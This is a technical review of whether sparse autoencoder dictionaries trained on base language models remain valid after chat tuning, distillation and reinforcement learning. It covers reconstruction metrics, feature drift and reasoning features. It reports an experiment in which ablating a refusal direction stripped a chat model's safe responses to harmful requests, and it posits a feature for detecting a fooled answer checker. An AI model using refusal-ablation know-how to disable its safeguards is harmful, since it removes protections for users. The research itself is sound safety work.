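Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's activations only slightly, so a dictionary fitted to the base model might reconstruct them almost as well afterward. Most of the evidence comes from chat models, where base dictionaries usually work. In the most direct test after reinforcement learning, which used a single small model, accuracy fell modestly. No published test appears to cover a distilled, mixed or large RL-trained reasoning model.

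### Two reconstruction scores

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary's error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVU = mean of |x − x̂|² / mean of |x − x̄|²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, 1 is no better than guessing the average, and anything above 1 is worse. Many papers report variance explained, which is 1 − FVU. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) divides by the mean of |x|² instead, which gives the same dictionary a better score because reproducing what all the activations have in common also counts toward it.

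FVU counts an error in a direction the model never uses as heavily as one in a direction it depends on. The second score, loss recovered, looks at the model's predictions instead. The researcher replaces the activations at one layer with the dictionary's output, lets the remaining layers run, and measures the loss, which is the average of −log(probability) for the correct next token. Setting the activations to zero gives a worst case to compare with:

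loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Take Mistral-7B Instruct, a chat model, reading web text. Its normal loss is 1.70. With a dictionary from the Mistral-7B base model in place at layer 16, the loss is 1.80, and with zeros it is 10.37:

(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 = 98.85%

This sounds better than it is, because the worst case is so bad. With the zeros, Mistral-7B's loss of 10.37 is the same as it would be from guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens, which gives log(32,000). A dictionary that raised the loss by 0.5 would cut the typical probability of the correct token by 39% but still recover 94% of the loss. The plain increase in loss is harder to misread, and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) uses it as the main measure. In the Mistral example the increase is 0.10, which cuts the correct token's typical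 probability by about 10%.

### Base dictionaries on chat models

Researchers first measured this kind of transfer in 2024, on three pairs of base and chat models. For each pair, they trained one dictionary on the base model and one on the chat model, using the same middle layer and web text. They then tested both on the chat model.

| Chat model | Dictionary | Increase in loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
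|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Frozen | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Native | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Frozen | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Native | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Frozen | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Native | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |

On Mistral-7B, the frozen dictionary is nearly as good as the native one by loss but clearly worse by variance explained, even though it uses more active features per token (126 versus 101). On Qwen1.5, the frozen dictionary damages the model's predictions less than the native one does, but it leaves far more of the variance unexplained.

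Lieberum and colleagues saw a milder version of the same disagreement on Gemma 2 9B, a later model. They had the chat version write 1,024 answers and reconstructed its activations with frozen and native dictionaries. The frozen ones raised the loss only slightly more than the native ones, but fell further behind on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A frozen dictionary would miss the new features, which would hurt its FVU but hardly affect the loss. If they're right, FVU is a better guide than loss to what training added to a model.

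The earlier experiments also show roughly how much the text matters. When Mistral-7B Instruct answered about 50 instructions, reconstructing its activations on those answers raised the loss by 0.30 with the native dictionary and 0.33 with the frozen one, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 on web text. So with either dictionary, moving to unfamiliar text added much more loss than using the frozen dictionary instead of the native one. The same could easily be true of chains of thought, which are further from web text than a chatbot's short answers.

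How well a dictionary transfers also depends on its layer. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained dictionaries on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version on real chat histories. Only the final layer's dictionaries did noticeably worse than on the base model. One layer-15 dictionary raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by only 0.090 on the instruction-tuned one. The smaller increase doesn't show that the dictionary fits the tuned model better, because, as they point out, predictions on the chat text may be less sensitive to errors. They also had no dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned model to compare with.

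*DLM-Scope* (2026) does include native dictionaries and finds the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. On the instruction-tuned version, frozen and native dictionaries performed almost identically at every layer tested except the deepest. This is not very surprising, because the last layers are closest to the output, which fine-tuning is meant to change. Researchers who can choose the layer should probably avoid the deepest one.

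### Outlier tokens and models that changed too much

The scores in the table exclude activations with far larger norms than the rest. These occur on less than 1% of tokens in each model. In Mistral-7B Instruct, they occur on about 0.2% of tokens, nearly all of which are start-of-text markers or newlines.

A base dictionary reconstructs the chat model's outliers very badly, and because FVU squares the errors, a few outliers can dominate the average. Including them raises the frozen dictionary's mean squared error on Mistral-7B Instruct from 1,327 to 724,350, with roughly one token in 500 accounting for more than 99% of the total error. Variance explained drops to 32.2%, although loss recovered only falls to 98.38%. On Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, variance explained falls to −160%. The native Mistral dictionary's mean squared error is 1,054 with or without outliers.

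Two studies can report very different reconstruction scores for the same dictionary if only one filters out outlier activations. Leaving out the start-of-text marker does little harm, since it carries no information about the text. But newlines in a reasoning model often separate the steps of a chain of thought, and a researcher may well want to read the activations there.

The failure on Gemma v1 2B is more serious because filtering doesn't help. On the chat model's own answers, the frozen dictionary's reconstructions gave a loss of 19.45, worse than the 12.73 from replacing the activations with zeros. This is probably because the base and chat models' weights differ by an unusually large amount. If so, the failure is more relevant to distillation than to reinforcement learning, which tends to change weights very little.

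Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to two models fine-tuned for a specialty. The first was MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on math problems. A base dictionary at one early layer raised the loss by 0.15 on the base model and 0.16 on the math model, while variance explained fell from 0.68 to 0.58. The second was a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, on which the base dictionary failed. It raised the loss by 0.51 on the base model and 4.21 on the code model, and variance explained fell from 0.97 to −10.27.

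A check that needs little compute would have predicted both results. Before trying the dictionaries, Kutsyk and colleagues ran the same text through each base model and its descendant and found that the average cosine similarity between their activations was 0.965 for the Mistral pair and 0.669 for the Gemma pair. Two cases can't establish a threshold, and the Gemma case added little independent evidence because the Python model came from the chat version, on which transfer had already failed.

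Of the models tested in this literature, MetaMath-Mistral-7B is the closest to a distilled reasoning model, since its developers also used supervised fine-tuning on math. But Kutsyk and colleagues tested the dictionary on this model only with the kind of text the dictionary was trained on. Their result shows that fine-tuning on math can leave a dictionary usable on ordinary text, but not how the dictionary performs while the model is doing math.

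### Qwen3-1.7B before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct test after reinforcement learning is a side experiment in *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a training method. The method uses a dictionary to improve GRPO, which normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The method compares the features active on each token with those in other attempts at the same problem, and raises the token's advantage if it resembles the correct attempts more than the wrong ones. The dictionary stays frozen while the model changes, so the method depends on it continuing to work throughout training.

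Zhao and colleagues fitted this dictionary to layer 21 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using educational web text. It has 65,536 features, and an average of 8 are active per token. They then trained the model for 250 steps at ten times the learning rate of Open-Reasoner-Zero. They added their method to GRPO in one run and to GSPO in another. GSPO is a similar algorithm that limits updates per answer instead of per token.

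They tested the dictionary by running identical math and code solutions through the model before and after training, which isolates the effect of the change in model. The base model appears to have written these solutions, since the "before" scores match the scores they report for its solutions. They report the average cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction, and the share of the base model's 1,000 most frequently active features that were still in the top 1,000 after training.

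| Text | Model | Reconstruction cosine | 1 − cosine² | Top-1,000 features retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Base | 0.957 | 8.4% | 100% |
| Math | After SAEPO with GRPO | 0.932 | 13.1% | 94.3% |
| Math | After SAEPO with GSPO | 0.940 | 11.6% | 94.8% |
| Code | Base | 0.952 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Code | After SAEPO with GRPO | 0.945 | 10.7% | 96.6% |
| Code | After SAEPO with GSPO | 0.949 | 9.9% | 97.1% |

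The cosines barely change, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is robust to training. The change looks larger when measured as squared error. The fourth column gives this error as a fraction of the activation's squared length, which is 1 − cosine² if the reconstruction has the best possible length for its direction. The values are approximate because they are calculated from average cosines. On math with GRPO, the error rises from about 8.4% to 13.1%, an increase of more than half. The increases on code are much smaller.

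A high cosine is also easier to get than a low FVU, because the cosine includes what all activations have in common. Suppose every activation has a shared component of length 9 and a perpendicular, token-dependent component of length 3. A dictionary that always outputs the shared component has a cosine of 9/√90, or 0.949, with every activation. Its FVU is 1, because it captures nothing that distinguishes one token from another. The real dictionary is surely better than that, since its features respond to recognizable concepts, but the cosines don't measure how much better.

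The overlap figures are reassuring about common features, since only 29 to 57 of the top 1,000 dropped out. Some of those may have slipped just below the cutoff. But the top 1,000 are only 1.5% of the dictionary. A feature can also stay in the list while activating on different tokens, so the overlap doesn't show that features kept their meaning.

Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a native dictionary on the final models for comparison or measure the effect on the model's loss. Their dictionaries for two larger models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Base, were much less accurate to begin with (cosines of 0.799 and 0.847 on math), and the paper reports no before-and-after test for either model.

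The training method is a further complication, because the dictionary influenced what the model learned. This influence might have kept the model close to the dictionary's features or distorted those features, as can happen when training optimizes a measurement. Zhao and colleagues also trained the same model with ordinary GRPO, and running the dictionary on that checkpoint would have shown which happened.

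Still, the result is consistent with the small drift that most studies find under reinforcement learning. It also agrees with *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which applies one fixed dictionary to 13 GRPO checkpoints and finds small changes in feature activity, mostly in late layers. After a short reinforcement learning run on a small model, the base model's dictionary probably still fits well enough to be useful.

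### The reasoning models nobody has tested

No published work appears to measure how well a base model's dictionary reconstructs the activations of a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, QwQ-32B or Open-Reasoner-Zero, either on ordinary text or on the model's own chains of thought. Researchers have generally trained new dictionaries to study such models, as Goodfire did for DeepSeek-R1.

Venhoff and colleagues did the same for Open-Reasoner-Zero at four sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their dictionaries wouldn't make good native comparisons for an ordinary base dictionary anyway, because they were trained on activations averaged over each sentence, from about 430,000 sentences of reasoning, with only three active features allowed per sentence. *Resa* (2025) applies dictionaries to distilled models, but as an aid to further training, and judges them by how well the resulting models reason.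 *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of open dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, lists comparisons before and after reinforcement learning as future work.

The missing experiment would take little compute. The *Llama Scope* dictionaries cover every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was fine-tuned from. Someone could run them on the distilled model's chains of thought, with the base model processing the same text as a control.

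Chains of thought are long, which is one reason to expect some loss in reconstruction quality. He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on passages of up to 1,024 tokens and tested them on documents of 8,192. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The error was leveling off by then, and Lieberum and colleagues also found that error in the residual stream rises with position before gradually flattening. Neither test provides much evidence about a chain of thought of 30,000 tokens, but neither suggests that the dictionary suddenly stops working.

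Mathematical content is probably less of a problem. Lieberum and colleagues tested their dictionaries on different kinds of text and found that they damaged predictions least on a set of formulaic math problems and most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament.

The best guess is that a base model's dictionary loses a modest amount of accuracy on models trained by reinforcement learning directly from that base. Distilled models are harder to predict. Base dictionaries worked on MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which is fine-tuned, but were useless on a fine-tuned Gemma v1 2B. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models received much heavier training than a typical fine-tune, so it would be unwise to assume that a base dictionary will work on them as it did on the Mistral model.

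### How a good average can hide a missing feature

Both scores average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the behavior a researcher cares about. A dictionary can therefore miss an important feature with little effect on either score. Suppose reasoning training creates the feature a safety researcher would most want to find, one for noticing that an answer checker can be fooled. It is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 20% of the variance there. If the base dictionary misses it completely, FVU rises by 0.2/10,000, or 0.00002. If the omission also raises the loss by 2 on each of those tokens, a large error, the average loss rises by 0.0002. On the Mistral scale, loss recovered then falls by about 0.002 percentage points, and both this change and the change in FVU would disappear when the scores are rounded.

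Something similar happens with refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares base and chat dictionaries on a Gemma chat model and finds that they do about equally well on loss. But the base dictionary is worse at reconstructing a single direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. The chat dictionary's reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original direction, compared with 0.86 for the base dictionary's. In terms of squared length, the chat dictionary loses about 4% of the direction and the base dictionary about 26%.

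A dictionary can also reconstruct a concept accurately without having a feature for it, by combining many unrelated features. The reconstruction error is then low, but a researcher inspecting the features one at a time wouldn't find the concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a problem of this kind in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Dictionaries trained on the chat model itself, but with web text, couldn't reconstruct its refusal direction from a few interpretable features. The problem came from the text, and training on chat data fixed it. Similarly, a new dictionary trained on a reasoning model could miss what is distinctive about its reasoning if the training data contains no chains of thought.

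Low loss doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary dictionaries with versions that have some parts frozen at random values, and finds that the two affect the model's loss about equally.

A few features may remain readable in a model that the dictionary as a whole can no longer reconstruct. Kutsyk and colleagues compared the activity of individual features in the Python version of Gemma v1 2B, where reconstruction had failed completely, with their activity in the base model on the same text. The average correlation was only 0.39, but about 10% of the features had correlations above 0.8. The researchers caution that this could be noise.

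## Whether features keep their meaning and use

Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it in one particular model. Further training can change which passages activate which features, making the old labels misleading even when the dictionary's reconstructions stay accurate. This happens in chat models. The most detailed study of reinforcement learning finds small changes, mainly in formatting-related features, but it didn't use a dictionary trained only on the original model. Some labels were probably wrong before anyone reused them, because many "reasoning" features seem to track the typical wording of reasoning even in the model they came from.

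### Feature drift in chat models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Running the base models on chat conversations instead of pretraining text raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and switching to the chat models added another 2–3%. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than those trained on the base models. As with Mistral-7B Instruct, unfamiliar text increased the error more than the change of model did. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries got only slightly worse at either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

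A base dictionary might work on a chat model simply because the activations have hardly changed. To test this explanation, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. If x is the base model's activation, y is the chat model's and ŷ is the dictionary's reconstruction of y, their two measures are

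explained ratio = mean of |y − ŷ|² / mean of |y − x|²

intersection ratio = features active in both models / features active in either

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The dictionary could therefore represent much of the change using directions it had learned from the base model. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. The dictionaries allow 100 active features per token, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

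The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, instead of creating new ones. They call this feature drift. The intersection ratio probably exaggerates the drift. Overlap is low partly because the comparison uses the tokens on which the models differ most. TopK also counts a swap between the 100th and 101st strongest features as a full replacement, even if their scores are nearly equal and neither matters much. An overlap weighted by feature strength would be more informative.

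A feature's old label is still right if the feature only activates more strongly on the same inputs, but the label is incomplete or wrong if the feature becomes active on new kinds of input.

Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows that a feature's label from the base model can mislead when applied to the chat model. They ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in each model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. They then used each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%.

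The base dictionary contained directions that could control refusal, but the base model's activations were a poor guide to which ones. The comparison favors the chat list, because the refusal direction is the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Features chosen by the same difference in the same model should approximate it better. The two models also received differently formatted prompts, which may account for some of the mismatch between the lists. Even so, anyone reusing a dictionary should probably keep its directions but relabel the important features on the later model, which takes far less work than training a new dictionary.

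### One dictionary for 13 checkpoints

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, by Du, Tang and colleagues, follows individual features through a GRPO run. The researchers trained one dictionary for the whole run, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Training a separate dictionary on each checkpoint would have made features difficult to follow, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 500 in another.

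They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math for 600 steps and saved it every 50, which gave 13 checkpoints including the starting model. For each checkpoint, they recorded the activation at the last token of every prompt. They pooled these activations, trained a TopK dictionary on the pool and froze it. The dictionary for layer 27, the main one, has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Finally, they ran each checkpoint's activations through the frozen dictionary and computed

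drift of a feature = average activity at step 600 − average activity at step 0

Drift was greatest near the output. The largest drift for any feature was 0.013 at layer 6, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27 of the model's 28 layers. These sizes are hard to interpret because the paper also lists drifts of up to 0.81 for some of the same layer-27 features in other comparisons and doesn't explain the difference. The increase with depth is more believable, since it is consistent with the poor transfer of final-layer dictionaries to chat models.

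The set of active features also changed gradually. Its overlap with the starting model's set, calculated in the same way as the intersection ratio, fell from 1 to 0.716 by the end of training. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 83% of their features. Galichin and colleagues found much less overlap in chat models, but they looked only at the tokens that had changed most. The result here fits better with the SAEPO experiment, where at least 94% of the most common features stayed common after reinforcement learning.

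Du and colleagues interpreted the features that drifted most by looking at the generated tokens on which each was strongest. Features that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX math blocks, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new solution steps. Those that became less active responded to the people, objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases. About 86% of the total increase happened in the first 50 steps. The researchers call the growing features formatting scaffolds, which seems right for paragraph breaks but less obvious for arithmetic operators. Runs with 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models also mainly amplified features for formatting and operators.

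These results don't test a dictionary trained only on the base model. The pool included every RL checkpoint, so the dictionary could learn directions that became important during RL and that a base-only dictionary might have missed. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned.

Even with this advantage, the dictionary leaves more than half of the variance unexplained (FVU is 0.521 on the starting model and 0.539 on the final one), and the method can't detect any change in that part. The last prompt token is also poorly suited to studying changes in reasoning, because the model hasn't written anything yet. The labels come from generated tokens, whose activations weren't in the dictionary's training data.

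Average activity, like the overlap figures for SAEPO, can't show whether a feature has started responding to different inputs. Comparing the inputs that activate each feature most strongly at step 0 with those at step 600 would test this directly.

### A gain mostly in format

Du and colleagues then tested whether the amplified features could reproduce the effects of training. They added the features' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27 and graded its answers on three measures. Strict accuracy counts correct answers inside the tags or box required for the reward. Lenient accuracy counts correct answers in any format, and the tag-rate counts answers inside the required tags or box, whether or not they are correct.

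| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers "around 80%" of the performance gain. It isn't clear where this figure comes from. In the table, the steered model gained more than the RL-trained one on all three measures, including 14.2 points compared with 12.5 on strict accuracy.

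Nearly all of the measured gain in strict accuracy comes from putting answers in the required format. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag-rate. If reinforcement learning had changed only the tag-rate, strict accuracy would have been about 0.275 × 0.533, or 14.7%. If it had changed only lenient accuracy, strict accuracy would have been about 0.308 × 0.092, or 2.8%, which is no improvement. The reported confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so the rise in lenient accuracy amounts to about four more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

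Steering can reproduce a formatting change at this depth, which is not very surprising because layer 27 is so close to the output that adding a vector there is much like directly raising the scores of certain tokens. The steering strength also has to be right, since doubling the strength from its best value reduced lenient accuracy to 0.8%. Du and colleagues steered only the starting model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same directions have the same effect after training, which someone reusing a feature would want to know.

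Longer training did improve the reasoning. When the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test, and the tag-rate reached 98.3%. A study of features after only a few hundred steps may mostly capture how the model learned to format its answers.

### Arithmetic features that the model needs

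Du and colleagues also searched for features involved in the calculations themselves. They looked for ones that were highly active in the starting model's rare correct answers, distinguished difficult math prompts from trivial ones, grew on several math tests during training, and dominated the later parts of answers. Removing these features' contributions from the RL-trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on grade-school problems and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, a harder set. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point.

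The effect was specific to arithmetic. Removing the features hardly changed scores on general knowledge or logical deduction, even though some were also active on the logic problems. In one example, the model still wrote what looked like orderly reasoning, but with the wrong numbers. Activity alone doesn't establish what a feature is for. A researcher who labeled these features from their strongest examples might reasonably have called them "reasoning" features, but the removal experiment supports something closer to "arithmetic".

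Adding the features to the starting model had much less effect. Holding them at a chosen level raised accuracy by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 points from reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues observe that the features stay active throughout the RL-trained model's answers but fade in the starting model's, and suggest that they are part of a computation the model has to sustain. If they held the features at the chosen level throughout each answer, fading can't fully explain the small gain. A simpler possible explanation is that the features' values must vary with the numbers in the problem. Removing the features would then destroy information that adding the same amount everywhere can't supply.

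Part of the 34-point gain may also come from better formatting. In the paper's other tests on grade-school problems, short reinforcement learning runs raised lenient accuracy by at most 10 points. If the gain came largely from answer tags, features that only helped with arithmetic couldn't recover it.

Amplification was more successful in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026). The study used a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several models at once, to find features that were more active in an RL-trained model on problems that only it could solve. Disabling these features hurt the RL-trained model, and amplifying them substantially improved the base model. Amplifying features that a model needs evidently doesn't always improve an earlier version of it, and whether it does probably depends a lot on how researchers choose the features.

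### ReasonScore

Most labels for reasoning features come from the text around them. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) made this approach systematic for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. The model is distilled and the dictionary was trained on it, so the study doesn't test reinforcement learning or transfer. It is relevant here because people would want to reuse features like these on other reasoning models.

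They first compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more common in the chains of thought and that suggest hesitation, reflection or exploration. They then scored each feature by its activity around those words, from two tokens before to three tokens after:

ReasonScore = (share near reasoning words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

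Each share is the feature's average activity divided by the total for all features. H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one word to 1 if the spread is perfectly even. A feature that is equally active around two of the words and inactive around the rest has an H of about 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its original size.

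The researchers took the top 0.3% of the dictionary's 65,536 features, about 200, as candidates. They inspected the examples that activated each one most strongly and its effects on the next token, then kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Steering with some of these features improved the model's accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition, amplifying the best one raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 to 20 correct answers out of 30. Steering with another feature lengthened answers on MATH-500 by 20.5% and raised accuracy from 93.2% to 94.0%.

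These are the best results from a larger search. When the researchers first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, 9 improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference and 8 reduced it by up to 4 points. They then tested the 9 best, plus one that shortened answers, on MATH-500 again and on two other benchmarks. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 could therefore come from choosing features that had already scored well on it. Longer answers don't explain all the gains, since the feature with the largest gain on the AIME made answers slightly shorter on all three tests.

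Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a dictionary on it with ordinary text and counted a feature as present if any direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 was present. They then continued training the dictionary after switching to reasoning text, to the distilled model, or to both. 4% of the features were present after they switched only the text, and none were present after they switched only the model. After both switches, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which switch came first.

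An ordinary base dictionary would therefore probably have no close equivalent of these features. The base model may still have the information, since a dictionary can represent the same thing through several other directions. The method also misses many matches. All of the features came from the distilled model, yet even the dictionaries trained on that model's reasoning failed to match at least 40% of them.

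### Reasoning or the words that go with it

ReasonScore assumes that a feature's activity around a word like "wait" is related to the reasoning that usually accompanies it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this kind of assumption on six models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the dictionary from the ReasonScore study. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, inactive on other text containing typical reasoning phrases, and stable when the reasoning is reworded but its content stays the same.

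For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's favorite tokens into the ordinary text, sometimes with the words that usually come before them. The size of the effect was

d = (average activity with tokens − average activity without) / standard deviation

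Between 45% and 90% of the features responded with a d of at least 0.2. That threshold is low, and the researchers used the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. With a threshold of 0.8, which they treat as a large effect, the figures for the distilled model were 46% on one dataset and 25% on the other. Many features clearly respond to individual words, but the highest percentages include many weak responses.

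Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the remaining features using Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, the model proposed an explanation, wrote non-reasoning text to activate the feature, and reworded the feature's strongest reasoning examples to silence it. The model had up to ten attempts per feature. None of the 248 features passed. Some activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

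They also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that activations during reasoning contain a cue of size 1 that always points the same way, such as the representation of "wait", plus variation of total size 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions. Each of those directions has a typical value of only 0.1. A dictionary that penalizes the total size of its scores effectively subtracts a fixed amount from each score and sets any score below that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a score of 0.7, but each of the other directions is zero more than 99% of the time, so the dictionary loses almost all of the other variation.

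This argument holds only if different instances of reasoning have only the cue in common. If the model also had a single direction for, say, "I am revising my plan", the dictionary could represent it as sparsely as the cue word. The theory shows how a dictionary could miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread this way.

The counterexample search may also be too strict. A capable language model with ten attempts might find counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the same search on features with undisputed labels, such as one for French text, would show how often it rejects good labels. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many features could represent reasoning jointly, or that one feature could respond to both a word and the reasoning behind it. They chose candidates by a different method from ReasonScore, so they didn't directly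 test the 46 features. But ReasonScore selects features for being active near particular words, so it is at least as vulnerable to picking features that respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A feature could represent nothing more than the word "wait" and still improve accuracy when amplified, because a model that writes "wait" more often may go on to check its work. Such a feature would be useful for steering but would be a poor detector of backtracking, since it would miss changes of plan expressed in other words. Ma and colleagues' steering experiment adds little evidence. They amplified three features in a Gemma chat model and found no improvement. On a four-option multiple-choice science test, amplifying one feature lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering had probably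 stopped the model from giving usable answers.

Format can cause the same confusion as wording. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for high-reward and low-reward GRPO attempts. A small set of features separated the two groups well, but these features may not represent good reasoning, since a classifier based on word counts also separated the groups, with an AUC of 0.75–0.83. Much of the difference was whether the model had finished. 99% of the high-reward attempts had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others.

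In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning and formatting were also hard to separate by intervention. When they suppressed the three most active features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chain of thought, the model got worse at writing LaTeX and boxing its answers. They conclude that reasoning and formatting share representations. The features may also have many functions, since the researchers chose them for overall activity and not for a specific connection to reasoning.

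Part of the problem may be that ordinary dictionaries process one token at a time. According to *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), token-level features predict most properties of a reasoning step no better than simple statistical baselines. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with token-level dictionaries. All the dictionaries used the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the same training text.

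After Wang and colleagues removed cue words from passages that contained backtracking, the token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5% of the passages, while the best passage-level dictionary detected 66%. The base model's activations evidently contained information about backtracking that didn't depend on the cue words, and the token-level features missed it even though the model hadn't changed. A base dictionary's "backtracking" feature that misses backtracking in a reasoning model may therefore have missed it in the base model too.

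## What reasoning training adds that an older dictionary misses

A dictionary can describe an activation only in terms of the directions it has learned, so one fitted to the base model has no feature for a direction that reasoning training adds, even if its old labels are still accurate. To find out what training added, researchers fit new tools to both models at once, or to the difference between them. They find many new features in distilled models and far fewer in RL-trained ones. Some of these apparently new features are probably old ones that training has slightly altered.

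### Where a missing direction ends up

Suppose again that reasoning training adds a direction, n, for noticing that an answer checker can be fooled, and that one activation contains 4 units of it. The base dictionary has no feature for this, but it has one for exams and another for loopholes. Their directions are perpendicular, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with n. If a feature's score is the activation's component along its direction, and both scores would be 0 without n, each rises to 4 × 0.5 = 2. The reconstruction then includes 2 units of each old direction, which captures 8 of the 16 units of squared length that n contributed. The other 8 go into the reconstruction error.

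A researcher inspecting the features would see exams and loopholes, as they might for a news story about students who cheat. If k other features score above 2, TopK sets both scores to zero and all of n becomes part of the error. Some combination of old features would usually reproduce n exactly, because most dictionaries have many more features than the activation has dimensions, but that combination might need thousands of features and the dictionary can use only k at once.

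Dictionaries leave a lot unexplained even in the model they were trained on, so a large error on a reasoning model doesn't prove that reasoning training added a new direction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the unexplained part in a Gemma model into features the dictionary hasn't learned, other linear error and nonlinear error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes some of it to poor fitting, such as features that never activate.

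### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is one dictionary fitted to two models at once. Both models process the same token, which gives an activation a from the base model and b from the later one. The crosscoder turns the pair into a single list of scores, and then reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder:

z = ReLU(E₁a + E₂b + c)

â = D₁z + c₁

b̂ = D₂z + c₂

ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each feature therefore has one score but two directions, d₁ in the base model and d₂ in the later model. Their lengths indicate how much each model uses the feature:

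relative norm = |d₂| / (|d₁| + |d₂|)

A value near 0.5 suggests that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 that only the later model has it.

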